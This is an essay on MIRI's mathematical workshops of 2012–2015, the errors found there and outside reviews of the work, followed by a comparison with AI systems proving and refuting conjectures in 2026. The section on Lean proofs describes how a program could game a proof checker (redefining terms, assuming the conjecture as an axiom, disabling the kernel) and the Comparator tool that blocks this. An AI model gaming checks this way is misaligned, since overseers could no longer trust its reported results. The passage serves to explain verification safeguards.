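Demski's second reason for wanting this came from the pilot's result. Suppose a program's estimates of the probability of φ tend to a number above 1/2. Then every estimate after some stage n is above 1/2. The statement that every estimate after stage n is above 1/2 is a true Π₁ statement, so the changed prior would give it probability 1. The same reasoning works for any other bound, so the prior would give probability 1 to arbitrarily precise, true bounds on its own probabilities, much as the reflection principle requires.

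Sawin then proved that any coherent distribution of this kind gives probability 0 to some true Π₂ statements if a program can approximate the distribution. Demski considered this a severe error, because probabilities are supposed to let a reasoner be partly right about mathematical statements it has not proved. He thought some of the failures might be tolerable, since they matched those the reflection principle already requires, but he suspected there were many others.

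Demski reported this on July 16 in a mailing-list discussion that Laurent (2013) had started about Hutter's *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*. He was writing only two days after the workshop and had little reason to invent the defeat of his own proposal. He also wrote that the participants had decided Gaifman's condition, which Hutter's distribution satisfies, was probably a bad idea.

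Hutter replied the next day that Demski had mistaken the purpose of the distribution. It was meant to model learning from evidence, not to represent uncertainty about true statements that have no proof. He said that someone unsure whether 1+1=2 should treat the axioms of arithmetic as hypotheses and individual sums as data. Hutter accepted that no program could compute the distribution, and called it a gold standard to approximate. He knew of no other method that handled general hypotheses correctly. Sawin's theorem limits how good a coherent approximation can be, but it doesn't refute this defence.

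In August, Demski said he had delayed answering because he hadn't known whether Sawin's draft was ready to share more widely. The participants were also unsure whether the result was new.

### The search for a logical prior

Slepnev came to the September 2013 workshop with a problem based on one of Dai's. In Counterfactual Mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for money. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you a much larger sum, provided you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays.

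In another version, the predictor uses the billionth digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for money if the digit is odd. An agent that can't calculate the digit should agree to pay, as it would with a coin. An agent to which the digit is as obvious as 1=1 seems to have no reason to pay. But if the less capable agent had to write the other's program, it would write one that pays rather than one that refuses.

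Slepnev wanted the smart agent to act on a "logical prior" inherited from its designers, under which both answers about the digit would still be possible. But he wanted the agent to calculate the digit first if somebody offered it an ordinary bet on the answer. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, he described three attempts to find such a prior, which were mostly his and Christiano's ideas.

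The first attempt adapted a method of Fallenstein and Christiano's that builds a consistent theory one axiom at a time, choosing at random between a statement and its negation whenever the theory so far allows both. The participants changed the test from "consistent" to "has no short proof of a contradiction", so that a theory with a false claim about a distant digit could pass. But with this test, the process can reach a point where it can add neither a statement A nor "not A". In ordinary logic, that happens only if the theory was already inconsistent. When only short proofs count, each of the two contradictions can have a short proof while the proof that combines them is too long. The participants considered going back to adjust earlier probabilities, but abandoned the idea because the values might have oscillated forever.

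In the second attempt, the participants scored each complete theory by the probability that it would pass a randomly chosen test of consistency. A statement's score was that of the highest-scoring theory containing it. The predictor also needs to know what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. The participants said that A would have led to B if "A and B" had the same score as A. This definition gives contradictory answers, because the axioms of PA can be consistently combined with either "PA is consistent" or "PA is inconsistent". Both combinations score 1, so by this definition PA would have led to both.

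The participants then turned to proof length. Suppose an agent won't take some action. The natural way to prove what payoff the action would have led to is to calculate it. But one can also simulate the agent, find that it doesn't take the action, and conclude that the action would have led to any payoff, since a false assumption implies everything. The second kind of proof is usually longer, because it has to go through the agent's whole calculation. So the participants imagined generating proofs at random, with short ones more likely, and discarding the invalid ones. The probability of a particular payoff for an action would be the share of proofs leading to that payoff, among all the proofs that connect the action with some payoff.

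The third attempt applied this method to several theories at once, including ones that might be inconsistent, such as PA plus "the billionth digit of π is even". An inconsistent theory can prove any claim about an action's payoff, but if the contradiction takes a long proof to reach, these absurd results have little weight. A program can approximate the probabilities by sampling finitely many proofs.

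The remaining fault was that an agent that gave equal weight to odd and even would accept a favourable bet on the digit without calculating it. To fix this, the participants borrowed another of Dai's ideas and had the agent choose a program to run instead of choosing an action directly. The agent could then choose a program that calculates the digit before deciding whether to bet.

Slepnev said this attempt succeeded and solved his problem "given a suitable prior", but he didn't specify the prior or give a proof. He named the algorithm UDT1.5, after Dai's updateless decision theory, and avoided a whole version number in case the idea turned out to be wrong. His notes are the most detailed record of failed ideas from any of the four episodes. He wrote them just after the workshop ended, so they are good evidence of why the participants gave up the first two attempts, but they are weaker evidence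 that the third works.

### Where the errors came to light

The table lists the known errors and failed proposals from these four episodes. Row counts can't be used to compare workshops with online discussion, because one row covers the pilot's week of refutations and another covers a misprint. MIRI didn't record whether Fallenstein found the December 2013 gap at the workshop of December 14 to 20, before it or after it.

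| What was wrong | Who found it | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masquerade and FairBot each needed a stronger proof system than the other | Slepnev | Aug 2012 | On a visit to the Bay Area |
| A longer search for proofs of cooperation didn't repair Masquerade | LaVictoire | Aug or Sep 2012 | Alone, while writing out the proof |
| The proof for the repaired Masquerade seemed to assume that PA+3 is consistent | Dai; Fallenstein filled the gap | About Sep 2012 | Online |
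| Masquerade cooperated with StupidBot when it could safely have defected | LaVictoire | Oct 2012 | Alone |
| Successive versions of Christiano's idea failed | The four participants | Nov 2012 | Workshop |
| A misprint made the main theorem on probability look trivial | tickli | Mar 2013 | Online |
| The theorem didn't cover axioms that mention P | Fallenstein | Mar 2013 | Online |
| The definition of coherence omitted the rule about equivalent sentences | Readers of a walkthrough | After the March 2013 draft | Online |
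| PrudentBots of different strength don't always cooperate | LaVictoire, after a reader's question | About Jun 2013 | Online |
| Demski's change to his prior gave some true statements probability 0 | Sawin | Jul 2013 | Workshop |
| The proof about WaitFairBots was harder than expected | Easwaran | Sep 2013 | Workshop |
| The first logical prior could get stuck | Participants, not named individually | Sep 2013 | Workshop |
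| The second logical prior gave contradictory answers | Participants, not named individually | Sep 2013 | Workshop |
| The draft hadn't shown that modal agents' moves depend only on their formulas | Fallenstein | Dec 2013 | Not recorded |

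## What the format added and what it did not

Nobody gave similar problems to one group that met and another that didn't, so we have no direct test of whether meeting in person produced the results. We can compare the workshops with each other, with what the same people did at other times, and with studies of collaboration in other fields. These comparisons suggest that meeting in person sped up work on ideas somebody already had and was a good way to find researchers. There is much less evidence that it produced the ideas.

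### What a week together made easier

People at a workshop get each other's full attention, which is hard to get online. In April 2012, LaVictoire thought that Masquerade formalized timeless decision theory. Few people responded online, and he didn't learn that it had a fatal flaw until he talked to Slepnev in August. At the July 2013 workshop, Demski proposed a change to his prior, and Sawin proved within days that the change had a serious fault.

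Criticism came quickly whenever several capable people had agreed to work through the same argument, and they may not have needed to be in the same room. Dai and Fallenstein dealt with the gap in the repaired Masquerade online, after LaVictoire had asked readers to look for errors. A workshop is a reliable way to get that agreement, but a good request to the right readers can also work.

The workshops also gave MIRI a lot of working time for little money. If we allow for the people who left the April workshop early, the five workshops of 2013 add up to about 470 person-days, roughly what two full-time researchers work in a year. MIRI estimated the cost of a small workshop at about $5,000, which leaves very little for wages. The natural comparison is with two researchers hired for a year, but nobody knows what they would have proved.

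The best example of specialists combining their skills comes from the Oxford workshop of November 2013. Fallenstein, who had developed parametric polymorphism, and Ramana Kumar of Cambridge, a major contributor to the proof-checking system HOL, both attended. In 2015 they published *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, which implements a version of Fallenstein's idea in working software. An academic reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. It requires both knowledge of mathematical logic and skill in building software. Introducing two people who have these skills between them could be very valuable, but MIRI's list of participants doesn't show whether Fallenstein and Kumar already knew each other or planned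 the paper at the workshop.

### What the participants brought with them

Many of the ideas were older than the workshops. Christiano came to the pilot with his main idea, LaVictoire had worked on Masquerade for a year before the April workshop, and Demski had published his prior in 2012. MIRI's review of its research in 2013 traces the "infinite waterfall" method in the tiling paper to work that Yudkowsky did between 2003 and 2009, some of it with Herreshoff. The two also worked on the Löbian obstacle in the summer of 2009.

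According to the same review, much of the work on timeless and updateless decision theory between 2010 and 2013 was done on a mailing list, mostly by people outside MIRI such as Dai, Slepnev and Armstrong. The list grew out of a workshop that MIRI held in March 2010, which Dai and Armstrong attended, so it may be enough to meet once and then work by email for years.

The workshops also varied a lot in what they produced. MIRI thought that the July 2013 workshop made less progress per day than the one in April. Five of the eight people in July had attended in April, but Christiano, LaVictoire and Bárász, who contributed much of April's best work, did not return. This suggests that who came mattered more than the meeting itself, though the topics also differed and two workshops are too few to settle anything. The September workshop had a strong group but produced no finished paper. MIRI's list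 of workshops, which runs to July 2018, still describes the September results as "being written up in various forms".

MIRI chose its participants carefully. It received 227 serious applications between June and December 2013, and by the end of the year it had judged 60 promising and was still processing 47. Twenty-three of the promising applicants attended a workshop that year. About half of them had little or no previous contact with MIRI, so the applications brought in people it wouldn't otherwise have found. But people selected for mathematical talent would probably have done good work under other arrangements too, so we can't credit the format with everything they did.

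Comparing 2013 with earlier years doesn't help much either. MIRI's impression was that it had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. It found this unsurprising, because 2013 was the first year it had tried to focus on public research. It also said that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013 than MIRI and all its workshops made that year, a claim outsiders can't check.

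### From the workshop to the public

A result helps other researchers only when they can read it, and for most of the series this took months.

| Result | End of the workshop | First public text | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability function for a language's own sentences | Nov 18, 2012 | Draft, Mar 22, 2013 | About 4 months |
| Cooperation between modal agents | Apr 24, 2013 | Draft, June 2013 | About 2 months |
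| Tiling agents, as revised at the workshop | Apr 24, 2013 | Draft, June 2013 | About 2 months |
| Sawin and Demski's theorem, with its proof | Jul 14, 2013 | Report, December 2014 | 17 months |
| Seven reports on self-trust and logical probability | Dec 20, 2013 | The following week | Under 2 weeks |

The longest delay came after the report was written. When MIRI released Sawin and Demski's report, MIRI said they had written it in July 2013. Until the release, anyone outside the group who wanted to use the theorem had to rely on a summary.

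Writing was slow in other cases. The tiling paper took about two months of researchers' time, a lot for an institute with one full-time researcher. MIRI then tried a different method for describing open problems. Yudkowsky quickly wrote down his thoughts in a Facebook group, and Rob Bensinger worked with several others to turn them into clearer posts. The first post appeared in December 2013.

That same month, the workshop participants set aside time to write during the meeting and just after it. This cut the delay from months to days, the clearest effect of any change in the format. It also made the reports rougher. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* described them as "quick and somewhat dirty", Hahn's rushed explanation confused a reader, and Fallenstein published an unchecked guess. Publishing quickly was probably still better, because a reader can question a rough argument as soon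 as it is public, as Hahn's reader did, while nobody outside could question Sawin's proof for seventeen months.

### The introductory weekends of 2015

The six workshops of 2015 lasted three days each and had a different purpose. MIRI wanted to bring together researchers with different backgrounds, discuss open problems from one part of its research agenda, and start projects and collaborations. Forty people from outside MIRI attended, and 35 of them had not been to an earlier workshop in the series. The immediate results were online posts. Judged by what participants had proved by the following month, these workshops did much worse than the research workshops of 2013.

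They look better if we follow the participants for longer. MIRI's list names ten of the forty at later workshops up to July 2018, and three of the ten (Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Demski) had joined its staff by November 2017. Demski had attended the July 2013 workshop, but Garrabrant and Eisenstat were new when they came to the first weekend, in May 2015. Garrabrant was then at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Eisenstat worked at Twitter. *Logical Induction* appeared sixteen months later, with Garrabrant as lead author. Eisenstat went on to work on the limit-computable reflective distribution and found the prior that nobody can manipulate through the order of proofs.

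Vanessa Kosoy, then at a company called Metaqube, came to the weekend on logical uncertainty at the end of May 2015. Later that year she wrote a draft called *Optimal Predictors*, on what makes an estimate good when calculating the exact answer would take too long. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked MIRI in 2016 for its best work of the previous eighteen months, MIRI chose five results, including this unfinished draft. The reviewers disagreed sharply about it.

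Jan Leike attended the second weekend on decision theory, in June, and had also been at the Oxford workshop in November 2013. In 2016 he published a paper with Taylor and Fallenstein that used reflective oracles to solve the problem of players whose beliefs must allow for each other's strategies. None of the thirteen workshops included both Leike and Taylor, but Fallenstein attended workshops with each of them. Leike later co-led a team at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and resigned in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). It would be a stretch to attribute that career to two short workshops.

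It is also hard to say how much the weekend contributed to Garrabrant's work. His co-authors on the paper about the first digits of enormous numbers included Evan Lloyd, who came to the same weekend, and Siddharth Bhaskar, who came to another in June. Their collaboration may have begun at the workshops, but all three were at UCLA and could easily have known each other already. MIRI also presumably invited people whose work already looked promising.

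*Logical Induction* didn't come directly from either kind of workshop. Four of its five authors had attended at least one of the thirteen, but they did the work afterwards. According to Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, it grew out of two papers that MIRI researchers released earlier that year. In *Inductive Coherence*, the probabilities respect logical relations between statements. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an algorithm learns from patterns in earlier results. The simplest ways of achieving these two aims conflicted, and attempts to combine the advantages of both led to logical induction. Unlike the research workshops, this work involved a small group returning to the same problem for months. The workshops probably contributed mainly by helping MIRI find that group.

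### Studies of meeting in person

Research on other scientists supports the idea that short meetings create collaborations. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady, Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned researchers interested in a grant at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions, where the people in each room exchanged information about their work. Two researchers who had shared a room were 75 percent more likely to apply for the grant together, but the rate rose only from 0.16 to 0.28 percent, so almost all pairs still didn't apply together. Because the assignment was random, talent or earlier friendships can't explain the difference.

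A cancelled conference provided similar evidence. In 2012 the American Political Science Association called off its annual meeting in New Orleans at the last minute because of Hurricane Isaac, after the programme had been settled. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) compared people who were due to meet there with people who did meet at other conferences, and estimated that the cancellation reduced a participant's likelihood of writing a paper with another participant by 16 percent.

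Both studies apply better to the weekends of 2015 than to the research workshops, because they measure whether people start working together, not whether they then prove anything. They also suggest that a meeting can matter even if it produces no results that week.

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century. It counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it was based on. Teams spread over several places were consistently less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place. Members of spread-out teams were also less likely to collaborate on the early work of forming ideas and designing the research, and more likely to collaborate on later technical tasks.

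This is the best general argument for doing conceptual work in person, but it has two weaknesses here. Nobody assigned the teams at random, and teams in one place could meet every day for months or years. MIRI's participants met for a week and then went home to different cities, so for most of the year they were much more like a remote team.

*Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation* (Brucks and Levav, 2022) did use random assignment. It put 602 people into pairs, some in the same room and some on a video call, and asked each pair to think of creative uses for an ordinary product and then choose the best one. Pairs in the same room thought of more ideas, but the video pairs were no worse at choosing. An experiment with 1,490 engineers in five countries also found that they had fewer creative ideas on video calls. Listing uses for a frisbee for five minutes is very different from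 looking for a fixed point, so we shouldn't expect an effect of the same size in mathematics. The result for choosing fits one part of MIRI's experience, where people judged ideas well online and readers who had never been to a workshop found mistakes that the participants had missed.

### Polymath

Mathematicians have also tried collaborating entirely online. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, the Fields medallist who later commented on the draft about truth and probability, asked on his blog whether many people could solve a hard problem together in public. He suggested looking for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which mathematicians had already proved with advanced methods from another field. In terms of noughts and crosses played in many dimensions, the theorem is that if you mark any fixed fraction of the squares, however small, the marked squares must contain a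 complete line if there are enough dimensions.

In the Polymath project, Gowers asked people to post small ideas online before they had worked them out, including ones that might be wrong. In *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (2009), Gowers and Nielsen reported that 27 people contributed about 800 substantive comments in 37 days, after which Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The contributors did online much of what MIRI's participants did in a room: they shared rough ideas, refuted them quickly and combined the knowledge of several specialists. Outsiders could read the argument immediately, though the finished paper took about seven months more.

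A later Polymath project ran at the same time as the workshops of 2013. That spring, Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. In June, Terence Tao and others began lowering this number, and they reached 4,680. In November James Maynard, working independently, announced a different method that gave 600. He then joined the project, and by the next spring the group had used his method to reach 246. The group was very good at improving an argument, but its two most important ideas came from Zhang and Maynard. The workshops built on the ideas of Christiano and LaVictoire in a similar way.

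Polymath projects often failed too. One on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which asks how evenly one can arrange a sequence of +1s and −1s, stalled in 2010. Tao solved the problem in 2015, using a step that the project's participants had found.

So a group doesn't have to meet to do fast collective mathematics. But the Polymath projects chose problems that were already precise, and they attracted some of the best mathematicians in the world. MIRI's participants spent much of their time deciding what to ask. At the September 2013 workshop, for example, they tried to think of well-posed problems in decision theory. If Lin and colleagues are right, this kind of work benefits most from being in one place. Nobody has run a Polymath project on a problem as vague as MIRI's, so one might have worked just as well as the workshops.

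### What the work was worth

In its review of 2013, MIRI said that the workshops had helped it find people to hire and had made concrete progress. They had also introduced many researchers to the problems, but these researchers then did less independent work on them than MIRI had hoped. Almost all of the participants were under 30 and had published little. MIRI thought that more experienced people would know more related results and be better at writing papers for journals. It also said that the leading researchers it approached most often complained that its work was too informal or too hard to follow.

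MIRI also concluded that people made more progress if they thought of the problems as part of Friendly AI. This was awkward for the original plan, in which mathematicians would work on well-stated problems for their own sake. MIRI still believed that outsiders could do much of the research, but said that people who explicitly had Friendly AI in mind had contributed by far the most. These people had usually also worked on the problems longest, so experience as well as motivation could explain the difference. MIRI also judged what counted as progress.

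The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight academics took part in the reviews. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the investigation, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Some of them already had ties to MIRI. Christiano had attended five of its workshops, Dewey two and Steinhardt one.

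None of the five results the reviewers considered came from the workshops of 2012 to 2014, although the HOL paper developed Fallenstein's earlier idea. Open Philanthropy had asked for recent work, partly to see what new staff could do and partly because older papers might have included Christiano's own. The reviews are therefore evidence about the research programme that the workshops started, not about the probability function or PrudentBot.

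The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared all five results together to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would be much more productive. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI within twenty years using deep learning. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the larger grant. Its reasons for still funding MIRI included MIRI's early work on explaining the risks of AI and the chance that the reviewers were wrong.

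The reviewers disagreed about how hard the results were to get. Open Philanthropy had asked them how long somebody else would need to derive something similar. For the paper on learning with unbounded delays, one reviewer thought that an expert could replicate the results in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. Another thought that any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The first reviewer also found several gaps in the published proof.

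MIRI had predicted much of this. Before the reviews, Soares gave a 60 percent probability that outside reviewers would rate *Inductive Coherence* as "meh", and 57 percent for the paper on delays. He gave the HOL paper only a 10 percent chance of a "good" rating, but the reviewers liked it best. He had also said he would be surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. After reading the reviews, he conceded that the proof in the delays paper was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

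Soares agreed that neither that paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was very interesting alone, but said the important thing was how they fitted together. Yudkowsky had argued in advance that difficulty was the wrong measure. He expected the ideas that eventually make an AI safe to be so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right, but many useless results are simple too. If a low rating for difficulty doesn't count against the research, its defenders need another way to tell whether it is succeeding.

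One of the advisers had written that he wasn't optimistic about *Inductive Coherence*, but could imagine becoming more excited if MIRI reconciled its two kinds of good reasoning. *Logical Induction* did this. In 2017 an outstanding machine-learning researcher reviewed it very positively, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of this review. Open Philanthropy now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable, but on balance it remained sceptical because of its advisers' opinions. In 2019 it gave a further $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019).

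MIRI later lost hope in the approach. In 2024 it announced that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time and would now prioritize public communication and policy. That June it parted ways with the team that worked on the theory of agents, including Garrabrant. *MIRI updates* explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but now doubted that such work would give significant results soon enough, because AI was advancing so fast. It also said that the team had done "some stellar work over the years". In the comments, a reader asked for a post-mortem on the research and on the 2013 decision to pursue it. Somebody at MIRI told another reader that the leadership no longer had enough hope in the team's research to keep supporting it, but that it was still better for the team to exist than not.

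## AI systems as provers, refuters and checkers

Two years after MIRI parted with its theory team, AI systems were doing research mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged help from AI, up from 4 percent in April, and that 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution.

Many tasks at MIRI's workshops started from something already written down. Participants might need to prove a precise statement, look for errors in a proposal, apply a theorem from another field, or check a draft for gaps. These tasks are the easiest to compare with what AI systems can do, because mathematicians have given the systems similar ones.

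### Proving a stated conjecture

After the four participants at the pilot workshop found the right form of the reflection principle, they still had to prove that some distribution satisfies it. They did so with an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, tests AI systems on research-level problems whose authors know the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 private problems in each of two runs, and 8 different problems in total. In May 2026, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues announced a record score of 48 percent in *AI co-mathematician*. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a new record on the institute's index of mathematical ability that September. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions,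 which is a reason for some caution about its models' scores on that tier. A system can also get the right answer without a valid proof.

Google's AI co-mathematician, the system that scored 48 percent, is organised a little like a workshop. A coordinating program first helps the user set a question and goals. It then assigns the goals to groups of agents that search the literature, write code or attempt proofs, while other agents review the drafts. If the agents can't resolve a dispute over a passage, the system marks it in the margin for the user. It also records failed approaches, whereas the pilot's participants never published theirs. The system writes all its proofs in ordinary prose, so a person still has to judge them.

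The First Proof project is a closer match for the pilot's last step. Its problems come from the research of mathematicians who had already found short proofs but not published them. OpenAI tried the first ten problems in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and sent the 39 resulting proofs to thirty referees, who didn't know which system had written which. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

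The Kakutani step is probably easier than most of these problems. Each condition takes about a paragraph to check, and the result then follows from a known theorem. A leading system of late 2026 could very likely have proved it if given the March 2013 statement. But the participants spent most of their week working out what to prove, so a system that could only prove things would have saved them only the shorter part of the work.

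### Open problems on a fixed budget

AI companies usually publish their successes without saying how many problems they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to avoid this. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, runs a website that lists 652 of Paul Erdős's problems as unsolved. In August 2026 he chose the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult. A person who settled any of these conjectures could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

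Each system got one attempt per conjecture, with no human help, no internet access, a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so that a computer could check the result. Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. All the other attempts ran out of budget without a verified proof. Astra's solutions cost roughly $10,000 each, about twice what MIRI estimated for a small workshop where nobody was paid much.

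Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it settled three more conjectures. The table includes the successes from the original run.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
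| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Graphs with enough edges to contain every small tree | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates of graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed, so repeating an attempt helped with a few problems but made no difference to most. The whole effort cost over $220,000. The results were soon out of date, because by October 29 people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release by OpenAI (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

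These conjectures are probably much harder than a typical workshop lemma. Mathematicians had worked on most of Bloom's problems for decades, whereas Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought an expert could derive some of MIRI's later results in days or weeks. So a low score on Bloom's list doesn't suggest that a system would fail at the workshops.

### Refuting a proposal

At the July 2013 workshop, Sawin refuted Demski's proposal for a prior that would become certain of every true Π₁ statement.

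To disprove problem 74, Astra, like Sawin, had to show that no object could have all the properties people hoped for, which takes a general argument and not just one example. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and its chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give joined points different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it came very close to needing only two. They allowed up to f(n) edges to be deleted from each piece with n points to make two colours enough, and expected such a graph to exist however slowly f(n) grew. Astra found a function f that grows so slowly that three colours are enough for every graph meeting this condition.

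Astra's disproof of problem 1 does construct examples. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., 2ⁿ⁻¹ form a set of n numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be less than any fraction of 2ⁿ you choose, if n is large enough.

AI systems produced several other notable refutations in 2026. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, as the company recounts in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. He said he had found it with Claude Fable 5.

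Google's AlphaEvolve looks for examples differently, by improving candidate constructions over many rounds. Mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the rest. The method only works if a computer can score the candidates, so it would not have helped Sawin.

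The workshop problem best suited to a system that tries both to prove and to disprove a statement is a conjecture from December 2013, that one version of parametric polymorphism would avoid losing strength at each handover. The conjecture was false, but it was already precise, so such a system could have started on it immediately. Sawin's task was harder to give to a system, because nobody had asked whether a prior certain of true Π₁ statements must give low probability to true Π₂ statements. He had to notice which property would fail. Once somebody had suggested that property, a system could have tried to prove that it fails.

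### What a Lean proof guarantees

The definitions, the statement and every step of a Lean proof are code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry", but the proof then depends on an extra axiom, which anyone can detect.

A program can also cheat such a check by redefining a term in the conjecture so that the conjecture becomes trivial, adding the conjecture as an axiom, or switching off the kernel. Epoch's benchmark uses a tool called Comparator to prevent this. Comparator keeps its own copy of the conjecture, requires the submitted statement and all its definitions to match that copy exactly, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. One still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in.

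One also has to trust that the Lean statement means what the mathematicians meant. AI systems translated 18 of the 68 conjectures into Lean. Bloom reviewed the translations, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warned that they might still contain errors and said the institute was looking for more expert reviewers. The original problem can also be ambiguous, so that even a faithful translator has to choose a meaning. In an earlier project, an AI system settled Erdős problem 741 under two definitions of a set's density and got opposite answers. The problem remains open under a third reading.

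The March 2013 draft on truth and probability contained two mistakes that Lean might not have caught. The main theorem applied the reflection principle only to sentences of L, which don't contain the symbol P. Lean would have accepted a correct proof of this weaker theorem, which doesn't cover the liar sentence. The definition of coherence also lacked the rule that equivalent sentences have the same probability, and a Lean proof that a reflective distribution exists could have used the incomplete definition without producing an error. Trying to prove in Lean that "φ and ψ" is as probable as "ψ and φ" would have exposed the omission, but someone would have had to try it. Readers of the draft found both mistakes by checking whether the printed statements served the theorem's purpose.

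A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). In the simple opening example of *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. Astra returned a correct proof using the correct factors, which Lean accepted. Somebody who saw only that the code had compiled might have concluded that the written proof was right.

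They found the same problem in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The company said its model took 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. At one step, the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the Lean version needs five, which gives a weaker bound. At another step, the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments.

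Bastounis and colleagues did not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said that its models might have found two distinct proofs, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If Hansen is right, mathematicians can rely on the theorem but not yet on every lemma in the paper. That would matter at a workshop, where people reuse parts of a proof. Fallenstein, for example, simplified one step of the pilot's argument and proposed extending the theorem to axioms that mention P.

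Formalising a proof can also be far more work than writing it. The written disproof of the unit-distance conjecture is 18 pages long. A later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked one deep theorem that the paper could cite. The Kakutani step would pose the same difficulty in any library that lacked the fixed-point theorem it needs.

People have already formalised much of the logic behind the workshops without help from language models. In 2013 Lawrence Paulson at Cambridge completed a machine-checked proof of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle. Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Fallenstein formalised versions of Löb's theorem in the language Agda in 2016, and Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi verified a central theorem of provability logic in 2021. Duclaux and colleagues' Lean proofs about FairBot with limited searches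 are part of this work too. Nobody seems to have published a machine-checked proof of the pilot's theorem or of Sawin's.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group settled one problem, the success rate was about 9 percent. The real rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out results it considered minor, or lower, because some of the published results may be wrong.

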